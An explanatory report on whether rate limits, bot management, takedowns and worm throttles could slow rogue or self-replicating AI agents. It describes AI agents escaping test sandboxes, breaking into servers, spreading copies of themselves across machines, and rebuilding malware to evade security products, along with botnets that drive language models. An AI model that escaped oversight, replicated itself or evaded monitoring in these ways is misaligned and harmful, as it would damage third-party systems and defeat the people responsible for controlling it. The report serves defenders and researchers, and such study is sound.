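# Can existing internet anti-abuse defences detect and throttle rogue AI agents?

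## What would a rogue AI agent need from the internet, and who polices it?

Websites, hosting companies, network operators and police have spent decades building defences against unwanted automation such as spam, scrapers that copy whole sites, and botnets, which are sets of hijacked devices that follow one operator's instructions. These tools and organisations make up the internet's anti-abuse infrastructure. Whether it would also notice, slow or remove an AI agent that nobody controls was a fairly speculative question until 2026. That summer, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the live internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company, and by early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Geo News' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* (2026). *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI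 agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported that in September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet within six to twelve months. It also reported that security professionals immediately attacked this forecast.

### Rogue agents and self-propagation

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, and run in a loop. The model reads the result of one action, picks the next, and repeats this until the task ends. A rogue agent is an AI system that acts on the internet against the intentions of its developer and operator, or with no operator at all. This definition depends on what people intended, whatever the agent's own goals, but usage varies. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) follows the computer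 scientist Yoshua Bengio and reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped human control and is pursuing its own goals.

The agents of 2026 may not qualify as rogue on that stricter reading. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, quoted the computing professor Vishal Misra, who said the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and blamed lax security in the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them. Misra may well be right, but the distinction makes little difference to a website. Its server has no access to the motive behind a request, and an agent that floods the site because of a badly designed task does the same damage as one with a plan.

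A program self-propagates when it starts copies of itself on other computers without a person doing it. Computer worms have done this since the 1980s. AI researchers often use a wider term, autonomous replication and adaptation, which the evaluation group METR proposed in July 2023. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes METR's definition, the capacity of agents to "acquire resources, create copies of themselves, and adapt to novel challenges". The wider term matters because such an agent, unlike a classic worm, has expenses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the abilities involved as making money, acquiring computing resources, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to changed circumstances or security measures, most of which require something that belongs to someone else.

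Self-replication doesn't make an agent rogue, since a criminal can release a self-propagating agent that does what its author wanted, and an agent can go rogue without copying itself. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes people who deliberately deploy AI worms from agents that replicate on their own initiative, and says the latter face additional barriers. But a worm that someone released on purpose becomes a rogue agent once its owner loses control of it, or goes to prison and leaves it running.

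### Where the model runs

How easily an agent can copy itself depends on what it has to copy. The weights of a language model, the numbers that training produces, fill very large files that are awkward to move. But *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that an agent built with OpenClaw, a framework for running personal agents, consists of small text files, on the order of 50 kilobytes. Such an agent can move to another computer without moving the model, as long as it can still send requests to a model somewhere. That leaves three cases, and the defenders' position differs a good deal between them.

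When an agent uses **a company's hosted model**, the model runs in the company's data centre, and every step the agent takes begins with a request to it. The company can read those requests and can stop the agent by refusing the next one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's stray agents of 2026 were of this kind. In the incidents Anthropic described, testers had told its model, Claude, that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. A company must first know that an agent needs stopping, and OpenAI learned of one incident from Irregular, an outside testing firm.

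**An agent on stolen access to a hosted model** uses a leaked key or a hijacked customer account. The company still receives every request and can cut the agent off, but the requests arrive under a paying customer's name, so someone must first notice that the customer isn't sending them. Keys leak easily. Fortune (2026) reported that stray OpenAI agents had written one user's access key, along with their queries for FBI crime data, into a publicly visible log. Cancelling a stolen key doesn't remove the agent's own text files, wherever they are stored.

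**An agent on an open-weight model.** Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. An agent built on one can use rented or hijacked machines, and no model company handles its requests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that once an AI replicates reliably, monitoring requests to a model and shutting down servers both stop working. That seems too strong as a general claim, because monitoring still works in the two hosted cases and a hosting company can shut down a server it rents out. The claim fits hijacked machines best. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe experiments at Anthropic with small models on cheap household devices and write that such a replicator would have "no centralized point to shut off". They also expect it might spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling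 over days.

Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, sees more room for control. Lee told Sabin that commercial models are a chokepoint, and that attackers who use open models avoid it but still have to pay for computing power: "Either way it's a clear leash we've never had on a botnet." His argument is persuasive for rented machines, but when a machine is hijacked, its owner pays for the electricity. The remaining constraint is that the model needs memory and processing power that a cheap device can barely provide.

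### What the agent needs, and who can refuse

In all three cases the agent needs computing power to run the model, network addresses to send traffic from, accounts on the services it uses, and usually some money. To spread, it also needs new machines. Early tests of replication covered similar needs. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* describes tasks in which an agent had to set up a rented cloud server and write a script to restart itself whenever the server restarted. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* notes that evaluators also check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet. For each of these needs, some organisation can refuse the agent.

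| Need | Who can refuse or withdraw it | Where refusal is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Model providers; hosting and cloud companies | Hijacked machines, where nobody asked permission |
| Network addresses and domain names | Internet providers, hosting companies and domain registrars; websites and bot-management firms can turn an address away | Traffic that appears to come from ordinary homes |
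| Accounts | Websites, and the bot-management firms they hire | Services that ask for little proof of identity |
| Money | Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges; courts can freeze funds | Cryptocurrency that never passes through an exchange; agents that pay for nothing |
| New machines | Cloud companies, for rented ones; owners, internet providers and police, for hijacked ones | Devices that no one maintains or looks at |

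Websites do much of the everyday blocking. Their bluntest tool is rate limiting, which caps how many requests one address, account or key may make in a given time. A CAPTCHA sets a challenge meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Many sites also buy bot management software, which decides whether to admit, challenge or block a visitor that may be automated. It often uses risk scoring, which rates visitors on signals from their browser, account, address and behaviour without showing them a challenge.

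Some businesses sell ways around anti-abuse defences. CAPTCHA-solving services return answers for a fee, using people, software or both. Residential proxy services route traffic through home internet connections so that it appears to come from ordinary households. Both kinds of business existed long before AI agents, and they matter here because a rogue agent with money could pay to get past some blocks.

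Hosting companies, internet providers and domain registrars (the firms through which people register web addresses) supply a machine, a connection or a name, and they deal with abuse by withdrawing it, often after someone complains. Police and courts mostly act through these same companies, by ordering them to hand something over or switch it off. A takedown is a larger, coordinated action to seize or disable the servers, domains, accounts or software behind an abusive network. Against botnets, the classic target is the command server, the computer from which the operator sends instructions to the infected machines. Defenders may then redirect those machines to a server of their own, called a sinkhole, so that the operator loses contact with them.

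Payment firms have uneven control over rogue agents. They may be strong gatekeepers when an agent rents servers, since the company renting them out expects payment. However, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* argues that cryptocurrency is so easily exchanged for goods and services that being able to acquire it is virtually the same as being able to acquire resources in general. An agent that uses stolen access or hijacked machines may not need to pay anyone.

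Hijacking bypasses gatekeepers throughout the table. A single hijacked home device gives an agent some computing power, a household internet address and a new machine, all without any gatekeeper's approval. The only way to prevent this is to secure the device beforehand. Once it has been hijacked, someone has to find it and take it back.

### Detecting, attributing, throttling and removing

People who say a defence "worked" against an automated intruder may mean any of four results, and a defence often achieves one without the others.

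Detecting an agent means noticing that some activity is automated, unauthorised or harmful. Attributing it means establishing who or what is behind the activity, such as a person, a company or a particular model. Throttling it means slowing it without stopping it. Removing it means ending its operation on a particular machine.

A rate limit applies to every visitor alike, so it can slow a rogue agent without detecting it. It is also common to detect abuse without being able to tell who is responsible. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki, under more than 3,700 names, with about 98.5% of the edits coming from addresses of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Such an address identifies Microsoft as the host, but only Microsoft can look up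 which customer was using it.

A rogue AI agent is easiest to remove for whoever owns the machine it runs on. OpenAI reported that when security monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, detected unusual data transfers from one of its evaluations in July 2026, staff isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detection. A website that detects the same agent can only block it from that site. The agent keeps running, even though the block would count as a success in the site's own statistics.

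The value of throttling is harder to estimate because it depends on what other people do with the extra time. Slowing an agent by two days may give a hosting company enough time to read the abuse complaints it receives and stop the agent, but if nobody reads them, throttling only delays the agent.

### The opponent that the defences assume

Most of these defences were designed to stop large numbers of cheap, repetitive programs run by a person who wants profit and can be arrested. Repetition lets a filter learn a pattern once and apply it to every copy. Because each attempt usually earns very little, a site can deter abuse by making it cost more than it earns, without having to make it impossible. And because a person controls the programs, defenders can cut off the instructions sent to them, and the person can be prosecuted. An AI agent may break some of these assumptions, though the evidence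 is patchier than the warnings suggest.

The assumption most obviously at risk is that abuse will be repetitive. Conventional malware carries a fixed set of methods, whereas an AI replicator could, according to Zhou and Freeman, figure out unfamiliar devices on its own. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, described the same worry about a worm that improvises in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* goes further and predicts a kind of natural selection, in which copies that are better at evading detection or earning money replace the rest. This would require copies to differ from one another and survive long enough for the differences to matter. The stray agents of 2026 were sometimes very crude by comparison. Fortune reported that some of them requested a single Vanderbilt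 University news page tens of thousands of times, a pattern that rate limits are designed to catch.

A spam script costs almost nothing to run, while an AI agent needs a model and the computing power to run it at every step. This expense should limit the number of agents, which helps defenders, but it also means that an agent may make few requests and choose them with some care. Defences tuned to spot high volume would then have less to detect.

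Much anti-abuse work aims only to make abuse unprofitable, because a spammer whose costs exceed the takings moves on to something else. An agent pursuing a task has no such reason to stop. Fortune described agents that traded more than 100 messages on public text-sharing sites to solve a task about cancer statistics in Iowa, an effort no spammer would have paid for. Raising costs might not deter an agent like this, but it could still stop one that has to rent its machines if it runs out of money.

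Whether the police can arrest anyone depends on where the model runs. A hosted model has a company behind it, with an office, lawyers and a reputation to protect, and in 2026 such companies did contact the organisations that their agents had reached. If access to the model was stolen, the police can still go to the company, and there is usually also a thief to pursue, unless the agent took the access key itself. If an open-weight agent runs on hijacked machines with no operator, the police have nobody to charge. They would have to deal with the owners of the machines, most of whom would not know that anything was wrong.

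## Have self-spreading AI agents been seen?

Researchers have built AI agents that copy themselves from one computer to the next without help, but only on test machines. In 2026, security companies reported several malicious systems on the open internet that connect an AI model to hijacked computers. All of them had people behind them, and in the two whose spread is best documented, ordinary code did the spreading.

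### From separate skills to a complete worm

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) tested self-replication as a set of separate skills in four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them on new machines, and keeping the copies running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The scoring was generous, because the model had ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. As *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out, RepliBench never ran the skills together as one operation. This matters because an agent that completes each of four steps half the time will complete all four about one time in sixteen, if the steps are independent.

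In 2025, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether 32 AI systems could carry out the whole copying process in one operation. Eleven replicated themselves, including one with only 14 billion parameters. An open-weight model with 32 billion parameters succeeded in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given that agent access to the target machine, so it didn't have to break in.

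In May 2026 the research group Palisade added the step of breaking into a server. Its agents received a single prompt and had to find a flaw in a web application, steal login details, copy a model and its supporting software to the server, and start the copy. An attempt counted as a success if the copy then answered requests. The figures below come from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, except for the last column, which is calculated from the paper's counts.

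| Model running the attack | Success, leaving out refusals | Success across all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
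| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

Claude and GPT models run on their makers' computers and have no access to their own weights, so in these tests they installed copies of Qwen. The results show how well a strong model can hack a server and set up another model on it, which Palisade treats as a forecast of what open-weight models will be able to do later. The refusals are a weak safeguard because they depended heavily on how the researchers worded the task.

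Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and installed itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human intervention. In repeated tests on a single isolated network, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third.

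The targets were easy, each with a single simple flaw and none of the protections a real company would probably have, such as rate limits or intrusion detection. The researchers also gave the agent the target's address. They expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding servers that are both easy to break into and have the graphics processors (GPUs) a large model needs.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, built at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, that dealt with more varied surroundings. The researchers released it for seven days on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU. Infected machines too weak to run the model sent their queries to infected machines that could.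 Over 15 runs, the worm gained control of 23 machines on average and copied itself to 20. The longest chain of copies was seven generations.

Owners can stop a conventional worm by repairing the flaws it was built to exploit, but the Toronto worm worked out an attack for each machine it met. It used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. But Guan and colleagues had planted common weaknesses throughout the network, so the results are weak evidence of how the worm would fare against well-maintained machines. They also chose not to give it any means of hiding, so the experiment doesn't show how visible a malicious version would be.

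Guan and colleagues write that refusals and rate limiting are "structurally irrelevant" to the worm because it needs no commercial AI platform. This is true of the limits that a model company places on its customers, but not necessarily of the traffic limits set by websites and network operators, because the worm still has to cross other people's networks.

In 2025, tests covered separate skills, or copying onto a machine that the researchers had opened in advance. By mid-2026, open-weight models in tests were breaking into machines, copying themselves over and repeating the process from there. The scores are probably already out of date, because the newest hosted model Palisade tested came out in March 2026, and success within the Claude family had risen from 6% to 81% in the nine months before that.

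These results measure what agents can do when told to replicate. The evidence on whether they would start unprompted is mixed. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster. The UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although success on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

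Palisade's agents left plenty of traces. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, so every copy involved a very large file transfer, followed by heavy use of the new machine's processors. But companies that work with AI move large models around every day, so these transfers may not stand out. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, which Palisade compares with the far longer median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. The Mandiant figure is from 2024 and covers all kinds of intrusions, so it may not hold for an agent that leaves so many traces.

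### Carrying a model or calling one

Both of the 2026 laboratory systems could carry an open-weight model with them, so no model company could cut them off. The malicious systems that researchers have found in use are fairly ordinary malware or hacking tools that call a model hosted elsewhere, and whoever hosts that model can refuse their requests.

Refusal can take time, however. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Sometimes the model belongs to a stranger who doesn't know that anyone else is using it.

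### Botnets with a model attached

CARBONATO is a botnet of servers that run Docker, a common tool for packaging and running software. It gets into servers whose owners have left Docker's control interface open to the internet without a password, which Docker has long advised against. According to *CARBONATO* (2026), a report by the security company ThreatDown, the company's researchers discovered the botnet in August 2026 when they came across an unprotected online repository of the operators' software. They collected 4.3 gigabytes from it in one day. Services that scan the whole internet had listed the repository since May.

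On each hijacked server, the botnet installs Hermes Agent, a free framework for running AI agents, and replaces one of its text files with 39 lines of malicious instructions. These instructions rank stealing keys to AI services above other kinds of theft. The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026) explains that the agent then waits for its operators to send a task through the messaging app Telegram. It passes the task to a language model, runs the commands the model writes, and reports back.

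CARBONATO spreads without a person's help, scanning nearby networks for new servers every five minutes. But 林 (2026), in *Carbonato 殭屍網路部署 AI 代理 滲透遭駭 Docker 主機*, reports that conventional scripts do this scanning. CARBONATO is therefore a self-spreading program that installs an AI agent, which is much less novel than an AI agent that spreads itself. Neither The Hacker News nor 林 says how many machines were infected or mentions a takedown. Language and time-zone clues suggest that the operators are in Costa Rica, but nobody has publicly identified them.

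Joe Security's *ToxNetV2*, published in August 2026, describes another botnet with much the same division of labour. Joe Security, which sells malware-analysis tools, worked out the design by taking the program apart. Ordinary machines in the botnet scan, spread and attack. Only the controller consults a language model, through a hosting service run by Nvidia. The model reviews the state of the botnet and proposes actions. Apart from some minor housekeeping, these wait in a queue until the operator approves them. Nvidia could presumably cut off the model by refusing the controller's requests, but the other machines could still spread the botnet.

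A third botnet, reported in July 2026, ran through Gemini CLI, a Google tool that lets the Gemini model run commands on a user's computer. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet*, reports that the hacker behind it told the model he was an authorised security tester. Antipov (2026), in *Ошибка 502 — и Gemini сам всё исправил*, links the case to the security firm TrendAI and reports that the AI set up a new control server for the botnet in six minutes. It's unclear how the botnet was discovered or whether anyone has dismantled it.

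In those six minutes, Gemini seems to have done a system administrator's work very quickly for someone who already had a botnet. This is quite different from an agent recruiting machines for itself. But it suggests that a botnet could recover quickly from losing its command server, as long as its operator still had access to Gemini, which Google could revoke.

### An agent that runs on other people's models

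The agent that Symantec reported in October 2026 depends much less on any one company. It looks for AI models that their owners have left open to the internet and uses them to plan further break-ins. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, the theft of access to someone else's language model. Symantec found the agent by setting up a decoy, or honeypot, that posed as an unprotected AI service. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that the operators sent the decoy their entire set of instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out.

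Those instructions allow the agent to run with almost no supervision, taking up to 100,000 steps without human approval. A directive the operators named "Skynet" instructs the model to keep finding targets, infecting them and installing cryptocurrency-mining software. The agent was also meant to take over more AI systems. 商傳媒's *惡意AI代理啟動「天網模式」 鎖定外洩大型語言模型發動資安攻擊* (2026) describes the design as self-sustaining, with each successful break-in helping to fund the next.

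If it worked as intended, it would weaken Rob T. Lee's argument that attackers are constrained because they must pay either a model company or an electricity bill. The owner of the exposed model would pay for running the model, and the owner of the infected server would pay for the mining.

Poireault (2026) notes in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that Symantec's decoy recorded the instructions but never ran the attacker's tools. The instructions are therefore good evidence of what the operators wanted, but they may have asked for more than the agent could do. The decoy also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people and programs looking for open models or trying stolen keys, so these totals don't measure the size of a botnet.

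Symantec's researchers said in October that the campaign was still under way, according to 商傳媒. Cutting off its access to models would be hard because no single provider runs them. Sysdig, another security company, cites a count of roughly 175,000 publicly exposed servers in more than 130 countries running Ollama, a program for hosting open-weight models. Each server's owner would have to notice the problem and block outside access.

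Other companies have seen the same kind of theft on a smaller scale. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes three operators who used the company's decoys as the model behind their hacking tools between March and May 2026, and Sysdig recorded a similar case in June. Several groups therefore now seem to use exposed models routinely, though the self-recruiting version remains unproven.

### Tools that rebuild themselves when detected

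A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used Claude but, unlike the botnets, had no interest in mass infection. Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, other investigators' name for hackers tied to the Russian state. Anthropic's threat intelligence team identified the operation among the company's users. The group had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government, diplomatic and defence bodies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

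The group's agents monitored whether security products had begun to recognise its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer flagged it, then prepared it for use again. People chose the targets and stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

Much of computer security relies on recognising known malware, and a new detection used to slow attackers down. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted this burden to defenders, because a capable attacker can now, at least in theory, get round detections faster than defenders can develop and deploy them.

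The automatic rebuilding depended on Claude, and Anthropic reports that it disrupted the operation. Losing Claude would have stopped the rebuilding, at least until the group found another model, but it wouldn't have removed malware already on victims' machines.

In November 2026 Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers. Kommersant's *Politico* (2026) describes agents that found software flaws and developed ways to exploit them without human involvement, focusing particularly on French websites. This is a high degree of autonomy in attacking, but it is different from an agent copying itself to the machines it breaks into. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the tools favoured speed over stealth and left conspicuous traces.

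### How far to trust the reports

Nearly all the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. ThreatDown, Symantec, Sysdig and Joe Security sell protection against the threats they describe, and Anthropic and Google sell AI as well as reporting on its misuse. This doesn't make the findings wrong. ThreatDown had the operators' own files and Symantec had their instructions, and both are strong evidence of how the systems were designed. The reports give much weaker evidence of how many machines the attackers controlled and how well the AI performed.

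These cases also skew towards careless attackers. CARBONATO's operators left their software publicly accessible, and the cryptomining group sent its plans to a decoy. More careful operators may have escaped notice. The cases with a known means of discovery were found through a decoy, an exposed archive, malware analysis or a model company's monitoring of its own customers. None of the cases came to light because a website's rate limit or CAPTCHA caught an agent.

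### How close any case comes to having no operator

One way to judge this is to ask what would happen if the people behind each system disappeared. CARBONATO's scripts would probably keep infecting servers, but the AI agents on them would do nothing until they received a Telegram message. ToxNetV2's model would keep proposing actions, with nobody to approve them. GTG-20006's agents might keep repairing their malware for a time, but nobody would choose new targets.

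The cryptomining agent Symantec described comes closest to spreading itself, because its instructions cover finding targets, infecting them and acquiring more models. It might repeat this cycle until it reached its step limit or lost the model it was using. But nobody has published evidence that it completed the cycle even once, and its operators still had to launch it and collect the money.

The laboratory worms spread without any action from their builders after launch, across machines that were easy to break into and, in at least some cases, powerful enough to run a model. None of the malicious systems reported in 2026 has been shown to do the same.

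## Can rate limits slow something that copies itself?

A rate limit can slow a self-spreading program but rarely stops one, because each copy usually runs on a new machine with its own allowance. Most of the evidence comes from the fast worms of 2001 to 2003, and only part of it applies to AI agents.

### The token bucket

Many rate limits use a method called the token bucket. Suppose a website gives each visitor a bucket that holds 20 tokens and adds one token per second until the bucket is full. Each request uses one token. A visitor with a full bucket can make 20 requests at once. After that, the site refuses or delays anything faster than one request per second. The bucket refills completely after 20 seconds without requests. A visitor's largest burst therefore depends on the size of the bucket, and their sustained speed on the refill rate.

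The site also has to decide what each bucket belongs to. An internet address is the easiest choice because every request carries one, but an office may share one address, and one program may spread its traffic over many. An account or an access key stays the same when the visitor changes address. A payment method can link accounts that one customer opened under different names. A network operator can limit a whole network, though this slows everyone else on it.

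How much a rate limit slows a program that copies itself depends largely on whether each copy gets its own allowance. A copy on a new machine usually has a new address, so under a per-address limit a thousand copies get a thousand times the allowance. Copies that share one key to a hosted model also share one allowance. Suppose that making a copy takes 200 requests to the model and the key allows 1,000 requests an hour. The copies can then make at most five new ones an hour between them, however many there are, so their number can't keep growing exponentially. The obvious way around this limit is to steal more keys, which CARBONATO's instructions already rank above other kinds of theft.

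A website's own rate limit does little against a worm that is searching for victims, because the worm may send each site only one request. The total number of requests is visible only near the infected machine or on a network that carries much of its traffic.

### How fast worms grow

The standard model of worm growth comes from the study of infectious disease:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected machines at time t, and dI/dt is how fast that number rises. N is the number of vulnerable machines, infected or not. The contact rate b is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches in a given time, such as an hour. The part in brackets is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm hasn't infected. It shrinks as the worm spreads, so more attempts reach machines that are already infected.

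At the start almost nothing is infected, so the bracket is close to 1 and the equation becomes dI/dt = bI. The solution is I = I₀eᵇᵗ, where I₀ is the initial number infected, so infections grow exponentially. They double when eᵇᵗ = 2, which takes a time of ln 2/b, or about 0.69/b. Halving the contact rate therefore makes each doubling take twice as long, but growth is still exponential.

CAIDA (2001), a research group that measures internet traffic, found that the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled about every 37 minutes. That makes b about 1.1 per hour, so early on each infected machine infected roughly one more every hour. Growing from one machine to 359,000 takes between 18 and 19 doublings, or a little over 11 hours,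 which fits CAIDA's count fairly well.

Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, spread far faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) estimated that it doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute. The 376-byte worm fitted into a single message, so an infected machine could send copies without waiting for replies. After about three minutes, Slammer began to slow because it had filled the networks it was using. This congestion acted as a kind of rate limit, but the worm still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

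The Slammer worm was easy to filter because its traffic was simple to recognise and used a network port that little else needed. Many sites began blocking it within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. Moore, Paxson and colleagues concluded that the filtering did nothing to limit the spread.

### What happens when only some machines have a limit

If a share q of all machines has a limit that cuts their contact rate to a fraction f of normal, and the worm is equally likely to infect machines with and without the limit, the average contact rate falls from b to b(1 − q + qf). The table shows how a very strict limit, with f at 1%, would change the doubling times of the two worms.

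| Share of machines throttled | Contact rate, compared with no limit | Doubling time, Code Red | Code Red, from 1 machine to about 1,000 | Doubling time, Slammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 37 minutes | 6 hours | 8.5 seconds |
| 50% | 50.5% | 73 minutes | 12 hours | 17 seconds |
| 90% | 10.9% | 5.7 hours | 2.4 days | 78 seconds |
| All | 1% | 2.6 days | 26 days | 14 minutes |

Throttling half of all machines would be a huge undertaking, and it would delay the Code Red worm's first thousand infections by only about six hours, because the machines without a limit do nearly all the spreading. Making the limit stricter hardly helps. Even if the throttled machines made no contacts at all, infections would take only twice as long to double. With 90% of machines throttled that strictly, doubling would take ten times as long, and throttling the last 10% would slow the worm more than throttling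 the first 90% did.

The value of a tenfold slowdown depends on how quickly defenders can respond. It would have given administrators a couple of days to patch their servers against Code Red, but only a few minutes against Slammer.

### The virus throttle

In *Throttling Viruses*, Williamson (2002) proposed putting the rate limit on the computer that might become infected. An ordinary computer mostly reconnects to machines it has contacted recently, while a spreading worm contacts as many different machines as it can. Limiting only new contacts should therefore slow the worm with little effect on the user.

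Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built this at Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol. Their program keeps a list of the last five addresses the computer contacted and lets connections to those straight through. When the list is full, a connection to any other address joins a queue, and the program releases the connection at the front once a second. If the queue reaches 100, which suggests that something is wrong, the program blocks all further connections. A person who opens several new sites at once notices a short delay at most, so a false alarm does little harm.

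The throttle stopped Nimda, a worm from 2001, in a quarter of a second, after a single connection got through. A harmless test worm attempting 20 connections a second lasted 5.4 seconds and got five through. The slower the worm, the longer the queue takes to fill, and a program that contacts new machines no faster than a normal user would never fill it.

Twycross and Williamson then released Nimda on a network of 16 computers, repeating each experiment ten times. With no throttles, the worm reached all 16 in just over 20 minutes. Throttling a quarter or half of the computers made little difference. With three quarters throttled, Nimda reached only about half the computers in the same time, and still hadn't reached them all after 70 minutes. When every computer had a throttle, it couldn't spread at all. The pattern is much the same as in the table, though the test network was very small compared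 with the internet.

The throttle limits what leaves a computer, so it protects other machines, but the computer it runs on can still catch the worm. That gives people little incentive to install it.

Putting the limit in the network avoids having to persuade every computer owner to install one. *Dynamic Quarantine of Internet Worms* (2004), by Cynthia Wong and colleagues, compared possible locations using mathematical models and simulations. Limits on individual computers, or on the routers at the edge of a network, slowed worms only in proportion to the number installed. Limits on backbone routers, which carry traffic between networks, worked far better, with an effect comparable to limiting every computer whose traffic passes through them. A few large operators could therefore slow the spread without action from millions of owners. However, they would have to slow suspicious traffic among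 an enormous amount of legitimate traffic, and they can see much less of what a machine is doing than a program on that machine can.

### How quickly defenders would have to react

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) wrote in *Internet Quarantine* that throttling every machine might slow a worm by up to a factor of ten, but that its growth would remain exponential. They therefore asked how fast defenders would have to block a worm outright to contain it. They simulated a worm like Code Red spreading among 360,000 vulnerable machines, with each infected machine trying ten random addresses a second. They counted a defence as fully effective if no more than 1% of vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours in 95% of simulated outbreaks.

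Defenders who blocked the address of each infected machine had to react to each infection within 20 minutes. Those who could recognise the worm's content and block it everywhere had two hours, because a single description of the worm covers all of its copies.

The 20-minute figure follows from the growth model. Code Red searched among 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible addresses, so a machine trying r addresses a second finds victims at a rate of b = rN/2³². With the simulation's numbers, that is one victim every 20 minutes. Defenders who block each machine sooner than that will usually stop it before it infects another. These settings imply a doubling time of about 14 minutes, considerably faster than the real Code Red, so the deadlines are stricter than the real worm would have required.

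Faster worms leave defenders much less time. At 100 attempts a second, defenders had to start blocking addresses within three minutes or content within 18 minutes to hold infections to 10%. At 1,000 attempts a second, even content blocking had to start within two minutes.

Those results all assume that everyone takes part. When three quarters of customer networks blocked the worm's content after two hours, the simulated Code Red still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. When the 40 largest networks blocked it instead, it infected less than 5%. Against a worm making 100 attempts a second, even the 100 largest networks couldn't hold infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted. They covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, and the worm spread through the remaining 0.3%.

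The internet's layout has changed a lot since 2001, so the exact percentages are mostly of historical interest. The comparison between blocking addresses and blocking content is more relevant to AI agents. Moore, Shannon and colleagues note that if every copy of a worm looked different, content blocking would work no better than address blocking. The AI worms built in 2026 partly vary in this way. The Toronto worm worked out its attack separately for each machine, and the agents in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* moved their files by several methods and set up each copy differently. Defenders facing such an agent might lose the extra time they gain from blocking a shared signature.

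### Few requests, but a lot of luggage

Worm throttles detect machines that quickly contact many unfamiliar addresses. Palisade's agents would probably have passed through the Hewlett-Packard throttle without delay, because each one connected repeatedly to a single target whose address it already had. A website's token bucket would have caught them only if they had made many guesses in quick succession.

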